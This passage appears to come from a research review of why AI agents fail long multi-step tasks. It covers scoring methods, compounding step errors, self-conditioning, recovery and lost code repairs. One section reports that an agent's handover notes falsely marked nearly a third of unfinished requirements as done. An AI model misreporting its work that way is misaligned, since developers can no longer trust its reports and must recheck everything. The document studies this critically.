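However, partial scores also depend on the grader's choices, probably more than strict results do. In the invoice run, the agent wrote 40 correct rows and no memo. It would score 40 out of 41, or 98%, with one check for each row and one for the memo, but only 50% with one check for each file. The strict result is a fail in both cases, because splitting a requirement into smaller checks doesn't change whether the work meets all of it. The grader can change the strict result only by changing what the task requires.

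More importantly, a user often can't use 63% of a result. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tests this for software changes that span several repositories (separately stored bodies of code). For each of its 171 real changes, the benchmark checks whether modifying only some of the repositories fails to produce the intended behaviour. For instance, if one program starts sending dates in a new format but the receiving program still expects the old one, the finished half of the change doesn't help. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of five models, solved 58.48% of these tasks on the first attempt. The benchmark selects changes that have to go together, so it doesn't measure how common such changes are. But it shows that for some real work, strict scoring describes what the user gets more accurately than partial credit does.

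Users also need to know which 63% they have. If Claude Opus 5.5's handover notes had been accurate, a developer could have trusted the requirements marked as done and worked on the rest. But 255 of the 826 items marked as done, nearly a third, were not, so the developer has to spend time checking all of them, including those where the code is right.

Strict scoring explains part of the gap. It exaggerates the harm when the missing piece is minor, and how low the strict rate falls depends strongly on the number of requirements in a task. But in SWE-CoWork the average assignment was missing more than a third of the tested requirements, and it would be hard to call most of those assignments finished under any reasonable standard.

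### When partial work is useful

Partial work saves the user time if checking and finishing it takes less time than doing the whole task by hand.

Suppose the reconciliation would take the bookkeeper five hours. If the agent delivers a correct spreadsheet without a memo, the bookkeeper can see at once what is missing. Spot-checking the rows and writing the memo might take an hour and a half, which saves three and a half hours. If instead a third of the rows are wrong and the errors are unmarked, the bookkeeper has to compare every invoice with the statement, which is most of the original job. This second spreadsheet could easily earn a respectable partial score, since two thirds of its rows are right.

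Partial work is more useful when the parts of a task are independent and the gaps are easy to see. A list of 40 invoices is still useful with two missing, as long as the gaps are obvious. A payment system that takes money correctly but can't issue refunds is much less useful, because a shop can't open with it. Unfinished changes to something people already use can leave them worse off, which is why SWE-CoWork also requires that existing functions keep working.

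Faisal argues that passing 63% of the tests is a genuine capability and that the speed is valuable in a team where people do the coordinating. This seems right, at least where those people would review the code anyway. A developer who gets most of a 3,000-line change in a few hours may well save time, even after repairing it. The SWE-CoWork results are, however, evidence against handing an agent an assignment and accepting its report that the work is finished.

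Partial scores are also useful to researchers. Nine of the 11 models in SWE-CoWork completed at most one assignment, so researchers need the share of tests passed, rather than the completion rate, to rank them or to tell whether a new version has improved.

### How completion is changing

Agents are finishing more work than they did at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. This figure measures completion rather than partial credit.

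The average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. The average can rise because the agents improve, or just because staff learn what agents are good at and give them more monitoring and less inference code. It also covers only one company's agents on its own work, where the people who delegate are experts in what the agents can do.

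SlopCodeBench uses a fixed set of tasks, which avoids the problem of a changing mix, and has results for several generations of OpenAI's models in the company's Codex harness. Between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, the core rate rose from 56.1% to 69.4% and the strict rate from 9.7% to 16.3%. In relative terms, the strict rate rose by about two thirds and the core rate by about a quarter, although the later model also ran at a higher effort setting and in a newer version of the harness. Most of the gain in the strict rate had already come by GPT-5.5, which reached 14.8% and solved only three fewer checkpoints than GPT-6 Astra.

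## How step error rates relate to task success

The arithmetic behind strict scoring applies to the steps of a run as well as to the checks at the end. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of completing a task of *n* steps is again *p*ⁿ. To find the length that the agent completes with probability *s*, set *p*ⁿ = *s* and take logarithms:

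*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. For an 80% chance of success, the task can be only about 22 steps long at 99% accuracy per step, or 223 at 99.9%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and draws an optimistic conclusion from it. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% could look like a plateau on a test of single questions, yet it makes the longest task an agent can manage ten times longer. The same reasoning can also support pessimism. Sinha and colleagues note that their assumptions resemble those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

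The formula depends on four assumptions:

- **Independence:** an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
- **Constant accuracy:** the agent is as reliable at step 200 as at step 2.
- **No recovery:** the agent never repairs a mistake.
- **Every step needed:** any wrong step is enough to fail the task.

All four assumptions are doubtful even in the invoice task. At 99% accuracy per invoice, the formula gives a 67% chance of reading all 40 correctly. But one supplier's blurred scans could cause several misreadings together, and the agent's accuracy might fall as its context fills up. The agent might also find that the totals don't match the statement and correct an entry. And if it misreads a supplier's fax number, the error may not affect the task.

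### Accuracy over a long run

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant when a model only has to execute a plan, so they supplied both the plan and the knowledge it requires. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

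Five of the seven open models in the main experiment got the first turn right almost every time. When they had to answer without reasoning first, however, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns. Under the formula, a 50% chance of no errors in 15 turns corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per turn, clearly below the model's near-perfect start. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones were also almost perfect on a single turn.

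The researchers scored each update separately, by whether the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell, either because the growing context made the task harder or because that context contained the model's own errors.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long history from the effect of the errors in it. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. The researchers call this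 *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 models. With their "thinking" mode on, accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards these models for succeeding at the task, or because the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step or recheck the total did not remove the effect, but showing the model only the most recent turns helped. That works here, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, because the model needs very little from earlier turns, in this case only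 the last total.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four without it, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 at 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These are 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to current limits, but they show that models that had all mastered the single step still differed widely in how many they could do in one turn.

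Adding numbers is very different from repairing software. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of general questions, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on one set of tasks in a simulated household. They warn that it is hard to judge which steps in such runs are correct. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it failed to generate a better approach, rather than because of self-conditioning.

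### What the 2026 studies add

How fast accuracy falls seems to depend on what a step requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored three parts of a long task separately: processing the current record, keeping a count, and recognising duplicate records. Errors in recognising duplicates became more common as the run got longer, while processing accuracy stayed roughly stable and the model made no counting errors. But with irrelevant text inserted before each step, counting failed in every trial. A single value of *p* would not show these differences between subtasks and conditions.

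*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small or old, on four synthetic tasks. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain, inspecting each node to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 always reached a target two hops away but reached one 16 hops away only 27% of the time. A curve of the form *p*ⁿ fitted the success rates better than either of two alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

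This result is consistent with constant accuracy, but success rates can follow the curve reasonably well without every step being equally reliable. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Some of that drop could come from a single early error that stays in a running balance and makes every later balance wrong.

Shortening the context helped in the running-total task, but in Mittal's experiment it made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Mittal suggests that the agents lost a record of their reasoning that they still needed. The models and tasks differ too much to be sure that this explains the different results, but the running-total result alone is not a good enough reason to trim an agent's history.

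Editing an agent's history is riskier still when its errors have changed something outside that history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, point out that earlier experiments on self-conditioning had no environment that an error could damage. They froze agents at 319 points after a wrong value had gone into the system, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. With a truthful note naming the error and giving the correct value, 66% of upcoming entries ended up right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in the system, lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

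This suggests that if the invoice agent marks the wrong invoice as paid, the harness shouldn't remove the mistake from the history while the ledger is still wrong. The record of the error can mislead the model, but it is also the model's evidence that the ledger needs fixing.

Bad context can hurt even newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a puzzle without the wrong answers barely predicted its accuracy with them (a correlation of 0.13), so being reliable on a puzzle offered little protection. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52. Agents built on small models can have a cruder version of the problem, in which they repeat a tool call that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why this happens.

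### Recovery

Agents often repair their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents resolved 725 of them without help (54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks). The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though a few took dozens. On desktop tasks, the share of errors resolved ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

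The formula can include recovery. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting harm, the rate of fatal errors per step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With 99% accuracy per step, repairing half of all errors has the same effect as making half as many, and raises the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success from 69 steps to about 138.

Among the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved every marked error, 18.0% when they resolved some and 20.6% when they resolved none. Partial recovery may have helped so little because one remaining error can be enough to fail a task. Runs with partial recovery also contained at least two errors by definition, and hard tasks probably cause more errors and make them harder to fix. These figures therefore don't isolate the effect of recovery.

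About one run in five succeeded with none of its marked errors resolved, so not every error is fatal, which contradicts the assumption that every step is needed. Of the runs that resolved every marked error, 40% still failed.

### A direct test of independence

The most direct test compares success on long tasks with success on their parts. For *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built 13 artificial environments in which an agent works with web services through their APIs (the interfaces programs use to exchange requests and data). In a typical subtask, a nightly data transfer fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report its value and reference number.

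The benchmark has 241 such subtasks as standalone tasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, in which later subtasks may depend on earlier ones. All 19 models attempted every task five times with the same simple harness. To pass, a run must leave the system in the right state and return the right answer.

Models passed 92.9% of single subtasks and 74.4% of chains of 20 subtasks. For the second figure, the researchers excluded two of the eleven full-length environments, in which no model had passed the 20-subtask chain. The grader in those two checks intermediate steps that the shortened instruction doesn't mention, although a reference solution does pass. Including them lowers the rate to 60.9%.

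If failures were independent, the pass rate on a chain would equal the product of the pass rates on its subtasks. Wan and colleagues calculated this product separately for each model and environment, so that differences between strong and weak models wouldn't distort the comparison with observed rates. For chains of two, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%.

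The gap remains when the two difficult environments are included. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, for which the formula gives a pass rate of about 35% on 20-subtask chains (0.949²⁰), but it passed 72.7% of those chains with both environments included. For the formula to give a 74.4% pass rate on 20 subtasks, an agent would have to get 98.5% of them right.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is selective grading. The grader checks only a chain's last subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can sometimes skip or fail an intermediate subtask without penalty. Successful runs on the clean 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. The second is correlated competence. A model that handles the early parts of an environment tends to handle the later parts too, so its failures cluster in certain runs instead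 of being spread evenly.

The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Grading every subtask in the chain would help, because selective grading could not explain any gap that remained. The difference matters in practice because correlated competence would be good news for long tasks in general, while selective grading helps only when the real task also tolerates errors along the way.

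The result is compatible with Mittal's, although the two seem to conflict. Mittal chose the value of *p* that best fitted the success rates on whole tasks, whereas Wan and colleagues measured accuracy on separate steps and used it to predict success on whole tasks. A curve can have the right shape even if its *p* differs from the agent's accuracy on isolated steps. The agent also can't skip a hop in Mittal's chain of nodes.

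Longer chains were still harder. Wan and colleagues think that length increases the chance of meeting the one subtask or final delivery that breaks the run. Multiplying average step accuracy would miss this, because the average doesn't show where the difficult part is. On the clean chains, most failures came at delivery, after the agent had put the system in the right state.

### Success once and success every time

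The five attempts at each task also show how consistent the models are. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. A user who needs the same job done every day would therefore notice a much larger difference between models than one who needs only one success in five attempts.

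The gap between passing individual attempts and solving a task every time is clearest in GPT-5.4 mini, which passed 68.5% of attempts but solved only 42.2% of tasks every time. For the strongest models, the gap was between 1.8 and 3.8 points.

These figures also show that difficulty varies widely between tasks. If GPT-5.4 mini had a 68.5% chance on every task, it would solve 15% of them five times out of five and 99.7% at least once. It solved far more than 15% every time, and no model solved more than 92.3% at least once. Some tasks are therefore easy for a given model, some are almost impossible, and others are solved only some of the time. Repeating a run helps only with this last group, and only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. It can also do damage when actions have effects outside the run, because a second attempt at paying a supplier might pay twice.

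### Drift away from the usual path

Some of the inconsistency may arise during the run. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical work with 604 tools. Each of 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times. Of the model-task pairs with all three runs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% (515) had mixed results.

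For each task, Lee defined a "canonical" set of tools *C*: those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by related models. If a run used the set of tools *T*, its adherence is

|*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T* ∪ *C*|,

the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. A run scores 1 if it used exactly the canonical tools, and loses points for missing tools and for extra ones.

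In the mixed cases, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The difference was not statistically significant halfway through the run, but it was by the three-quarter mark. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too (the base rate was 18.1%). Lee concludes that failure often comes from gradual, self-reinforcing drift, which would violate the assumptions of independence and constant accuracy.

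The clustering of unusual calls is convincing, but the causal conclusion is less so. Holding the model and task fixed rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but the agent may still run into trouble first, perhaps by passing a wrong argument to a normal tool, and try unusual tools as a result. That would also produce a gap that appears late. Unusual calls also clustered in successful runs, only slightly less strongly. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment that would steer agents back to the path midway.

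Lee suggests restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter mark, and estimates that this would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee also calculated this estimate from the observed relationship, and did not restart any runs to test it.

### The half-life model

Steps are an awkward unit of task length, because one agent may take ten steps on a task where another takes thirty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measured tasks by how long they take a person. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research engineering.

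Ord proposed that each agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of human working time, given success so far, never changes. Success then falls by half with every additional half-life *h*, so the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

0.5^(*t*/*h*).

This constant-hazard model is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Under it, an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the half-life, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, or about a quarter, which Ord considered close given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons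 are generally a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons, where a constant hazard implies about a third.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ). In this curve, *k* = 1 means a constant hazard, and a smaller *k* means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Agents would then do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the half-life model predicts. Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long.

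In a 2025 footnote, Ord had already raised another explanation for the apparent decline in the hazard. Suppose an agent's half-life is ten minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. At one hour, the agent completes about 43% of tasks. A constant hazard would imply 18% at two hours, the square of 43%, but the actual figure is 35%, because nearly all the successes now come from the easier tasks. The overall hazard therefore seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

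Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no amount of data on success rates by task length can distinguish these explanations when the curve has its usual shape. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them under some assumptions. If the hazard is constant, two runs both survive a one-hour task exactly as often as one run survives a two-hour task of the same difficulty (35% of the time in the example). If both one-hour runs succeed more often than the two-hour run, the hazard must be rising within tasks, and if less often, it must be falling.

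Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in one release of the data, including o3 and GPT-5, the results suggested a rising hazard. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

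The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, but the data cannot confirm either assumption. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent from the beginning. Zhao suggests testing this by running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, but METR's data include no such runs.

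## How runs go wrong, step by step

Success rates show how often agents fail at long tasks, but finding where an agent first goes wrong requires reading the runs. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 tasks in a command-line terminal (which they call "computer use"), 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The terminal and software runs came from models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

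### Four kinds of run

Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A mistake, as defined earlier, is a committed decision that is wrong on the evidence available and leads away from any solution. Two people searched each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. That is good agreement for such a difficult judgement, but they still disagreed about a fair number of runs.

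Sorting the runs by outcome and by whether they contain a first mistake gives four groups:

| | First mistake found | No first mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| **Task solved** | 343 (14%) | about 808 (32%, derived) |
| **Task not solved** | about 779 (31%, derived) | 588 (23%) |

The paper reports the figures 343 and 588. The other two come by subtraction from its totals of 2,518 runs and 1,122 runs with a first mistake. They are approximate because the paper's counts differ by a few runs from place to place.

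About 30% of the solved runs contain a mistake, yet annotators found no first mistake in 43% of the failed runs. The share was 50% for software repairs, 43% for terminal tasks and 28% for the biology analyses.

### Failures without a decisive mistake

These 588 runs are the diffuse failures described earlier. Several slightly weak decisions may add up in them, so some steps may be unsound even though none was marked as a mistake. The definition of a mistake covers only decisions that the agent commits to, so it can also miss omissions. If an agent never opens a file it needed to read, an annotator may have no step to mark as wrong.

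The share of failures that look diffuse probably also depends on what annotators are asked to find. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to find the earliest mistake responsible for each of 486 failed runs. At least two of the three annotators chose the same step in 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps. The tasks differed from those of Rahman and colleagues, but annotators may also be more likely to find a responsible step when they know that a run failed and have to name one.

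Even when annotators can identify the step that made a run fail, the run usually contains other errors. In a pilot study of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors, between seven and eight per run. Of the 331 that were not the critical error in their run, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), and 104 persisted to the end. The remaining 22 were never repaired but did no harm. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the number. The first mistake in a run is therefore not necessarily the one that made it fail.

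Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, tested the effect of removing one cause of failure. They studied 400 runs by four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, and checked the factual claims about the code and the task in the models' reasoning. In one run, the agent's reasoning included the claim that the existing code handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. This error made the repair wrong, although nothing else about how the agent worked looked unusual.

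The researchers traced 127 of the 188 failed repairs to false claims like this one. They then replayed runs up to the point of submission and corrected the claim. The agent fixed the defect linked to the claim in 89.0% of cases, but the repair passed the benchmark's tests in only 11.5%, because other defects remained or because the tests didn't cover the behaviour the agent had fixed. Correcting the claim when it first appeared might have rescued more runs, since later work may have relied on it.

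This is fairly strong evidence that many failures have several causes, at least on hard software tasks. A reviewer who finds an error learns little about whether the run failed, since 96.7% of the solved runs also contained at least one false claim.

### Root and inherited mistakes

Some mistakes result from earlier ones. If the invoice agent treats an April bank statement as the March one, that is a root mistake, meaning one that no earlier mistake caused. If it then searches the statement 20 times for the March payments, those searches are inherited mistakes.

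Rahman and colleagues had a language model make this distinction for 6,967 mistakes in the software and terminal runs, and sort them into ten families. The four largest were:

| Family | Example | Share of all mistakes | Root mistakes within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Running an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | Choosing an approach that can't work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | Assuming something false about the code | 10.8% | 69% |
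| Tools and environment | Assuming that a program is installed | 6.9% | 75% |

Action mistakes are the most common kind, but about two thirds of them result from earlier mistakes. Action mistakes make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning mistakes together make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. The paper concludes that failures start with bad reasoning and planning, and that bad actions are mostly consequences.

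That is a fair description of first mistakes, but it understates how much trouble actions cause. Action mistakes are so numerous that they also include the most root mistakes. The percentages imply about 1,100, compared with about 770 in planning and 520 in reasoning. An agent that always reasoned well would still have many chances to start a problem by giving a command the wrong option or editing the wrong file.

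Inherited mistakes make up a larger share of all mistakes as a run goes on. The share of root mistakes falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Someone who reads only the end of a failed run will therefore mostly see the consequences of earlier mistakes.

These figures depend on a model's judgement of cause and effect, which is less reliable than the human labels of which steps were wrong. A second model agreed with the first reasonably well on whether a mistake was root or inherited (a kappa of 0.64) and on its family (0.66). Agreement on the 88 detailed categories was only 0.30, so rankings of specific mistakes are not very reliable.

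### How mistakes spread

The human labels also show that mistakes cluster. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In software repairs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Even so, most streaks of wrong steps are short. If a wrong step leads to another with probability *q*, and *q* stays the same throughout the streak, the average length of a streak is

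1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1 / (1 − *q*).

This gives about 1.7 steps for software repairs and 2.4 for terminal tasks. Runs with a mistake averaged more wrong steps than that, with 2.8 in software and 7.5 in the terminal. The average terminal run with a mistake therefore went wrong about three separate times, with correct steps in between.

The clustering does not by itself prove that one mistake causes the next. Suppose that in one run out of ten, the task is far beyond an agent's ability and it gets 70% of its steps wrong, while in every other run it gets only 3% wrong. Suppose also that no step affects any other and that all runs are equally long. Across all runs, a step would still be wrong about 5% of the time after a correct step and 51% after a wrong one, which is close to the real figures for terminal tasks.

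Some errors surely do spread to later steps. If a command fails to create a file, later commands that use the file will fail too, and the self-conditioning experiments showed that earlier errors in the context can cause new ones. But we can't tell from the labels alone how much of the 11- to 14-fold difference comes from this spread and how much comes from some runs being harder than others. Comparing steps within the same run, or across repeated runs of the same task, would help separate the two.

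### Why returning to correct steps is not recovery

Although streaks of wrong steps are short, agents usually fail to recover from mistakes in the terminal. After making a mistake, they solved only 19% of terminal tasks, compared with 72% of software repairs.

A correct step after a mistake shows only that the agent acted sensibly in the situation it had created. Suppose the invoice agent marks the wrong invoice as paid and then enters the next 30 correctly. The streak of errors lasted only one step, but the ledger is still wrong at the end because none of the later entries fixed the mistake. This is why Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered only if the agent then solves the task.

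Noticing a mistake seems to have only a limited effect on whether an agent completes its task. When reasoning about software repairs, agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they usually solved the task. In the terminal, they usually noticed the mistake and still failed. The paper attributes this difference to feedback from the environment. Software projects often come with tests that can expose an error the agent overlooked and confirm the repair, while a terminal task may offer no such confirmation.

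Within each domain, agents also recovered about as often whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In software repairs, they recovered in 76% of runs in both cases. (This is above the overall 72%, possibly because some runs recorded no reasoning and so couldn't be checked for signs of noticing.) In the terminal, they recovered in 18% of runs if they had noticed and 16% if they had not. Pooling the two domains would make noticing look harmful, because agents noticed mistakes mostly in the terminal, where they rarely recovered anyway.

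The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate feedback from other differences between the domains. Terminals also print error messages, and failing runs on the terminal tasks may have been harder to rescue. A better experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without tests they could run. Rahman and colleagues warn that their findings on recovery, noticing and differences between domains rest on smaller samples and are only "directional". Their discussion still contains a placeholder for a fuller analysis.

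The contrast between domains also complicates one of the paper's main claims. Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which an agent makes a first mistake, never notices it, carries on without correcting it and fails. Each of these outcomes is common among runs with a first mistake. The agent never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of them, carried on in 72.6% and failed in 69.5%. But all three occurred together in only 13.7%, compared with the roughly 19% expected if they were unrelated. The figure is probably lower because agents overlooked mistakes mostly in software repairs, which they often went on to complete.

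Agents may also be able to undo their mistakes but seldom do so. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They replayed the beginning of a successful run, then took it off course with a series of wrong actions. They let the agent continue from there and checked whether it restored the earlier state well enough for the rest of the recorded actions to complete the task.

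Agents that carried on rarely restored the earlier state. When the researchers told a model to return to that state, the success rate rose more than tenfold. Requiring a full return is a demanding definition of recovery, because an agent can often fix an error without putting everything back as it was. Duan and colleagues, who counted any resolution, found that agents resolved more than half of their errors on desktop tasks. Still, the increase suggests that agents sometimes fail to recover because they don't try to go back. Bang and colleagues also found that poor attempts at restoring a state could make a run worse.

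### Runs that end on a correct step

Most failed runs don't end with an obvious error. Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent if annotators labelled the run's last step correct. Across software and terminal tasks, 84.1% of failures were silent according to the paper's text, and 83.5% according to a figure caption. The caption gives 70.7% for software repairs and 87.6% for terminal tasks.

These percentages include the diffuse failures, which count as silent because annotators found no wrong step in them. Without them, the paper's numbers imply that about 41% of failed software runs and 78% of failed terminal runs ended silently. So when annotators found a mistake in a failed software repair, the last step was wrong more often than not.

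A reviewer can learn almost nothing from the last step of a failed run in the terminal. Annotators labelled 89% of all steps in the terminal correct, and the last step of a failed run looked correct about as often as any other. A silent failure can also happen without a false report of success, for example when an agent reaches its step limit just after sensibly listing the files in a folder.

### Correct code that doesn't survive

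Agents sometimes fail after finding the right part of a program, or even after writing the right repair. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Coherence Collapse* by comparing each of 16,758 coding runs, from seven models, with a reference repair. A short listing under the same title by DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, describes the study's purpose as separating failures to find the right code from failures to maintain a coherent solution.

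On SWE-bench Verified, the five more capable models had edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failures with either the SWE-agent or OpenHands harness. A run counted as editing the right functions if it changed at least half of those changed in the reference repair, so some of these runs also missed a place that needed editing. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, the same models had edited the right functions in only 21–33% of their failures with SWE-agent. Most of the other runs failed earlier, because the agent didn't open the right files or read the right functions.

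Kim and colleagues then classified 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified in which agents had edited the right functions. They put 363 of them (39.7%) down to *coherence collapse*, in which an agent reaches the right code and then overwrites it or keeps changing it without arriving at a working repair. The term covers two different problems:

- **Thrashing (266 runs):** the agent edited the right file at least three times, and none of those edits survived in the final version.
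- **Lost repairs (97 runs):** the agent wrote something that resembled the reference repair, then overwrote or damaged it.

Only the second group is evidence that agents destroy good work, and much of it is indirect. Of the 97 lost repairs, 5 had matched the reference exactly and 25 had nearly matched it. Most of the others had matched it only in part and may never have worked.

In one of the five exact cases, Qwen3-32B was repairing Django, a framework for building websites. A piece of code applied a length limit without checking whether one was set, and at turn 34 the agent added the missing check. Fourteen steps later it tried the same change again, but it replaced a larger block of text and deleted a line that the program needed. Its final submission contained only a script for reproducing the bug, with no repair. When the researchers submitted the earlier versions from all five runs,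 every one passed the full set of tests.

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured the loss of correct repairs more directly. They saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each distinct version, without showing the agent the results. Among runs that reached a correct version, 61–96% kept it to the end, depending on the model and benchmark. Another 3–31% broke it and then repaired it, and 1–8% ended with it broken. For GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in this comparison, 4% of these runs ended with the code broken.

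Lost repairs account for roughly 1–8% of failed runs in the four settings where Cim and colleagues also report how many tasks each model solved. Losing a correct repair is therefore a real but fairly small problem. In most failed coding runs, the agent never had a version that passed.

Thrashing is more common, and its cause is harder to establish. It accounted for 10.5% of the classified failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest quarter, while lost repairs stayed at 10–11% throughout. A long history may make agents less coherent, but repeatedly trying new edits also makes a run longer.

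### Evidence from other kinds of work

Most of this evidence comes from coding and command-line tasks. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) review 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks, including ones for travel planning, web browsing and work shared among several agents. They conclude that agents that can do the parts of a task do not reliably complete the whole, and that failures compound non-linearly as tasks get longer.

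On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a multi-day trip, GPT-4 met every constraint in only 0.6% of its plans, although it met individual constraints far more often. A later reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system that combined a model with a formal checking program reached about 65%. According to the review, the failures occurred partly because agents lost track of which constraints they had already satisfied or broken.

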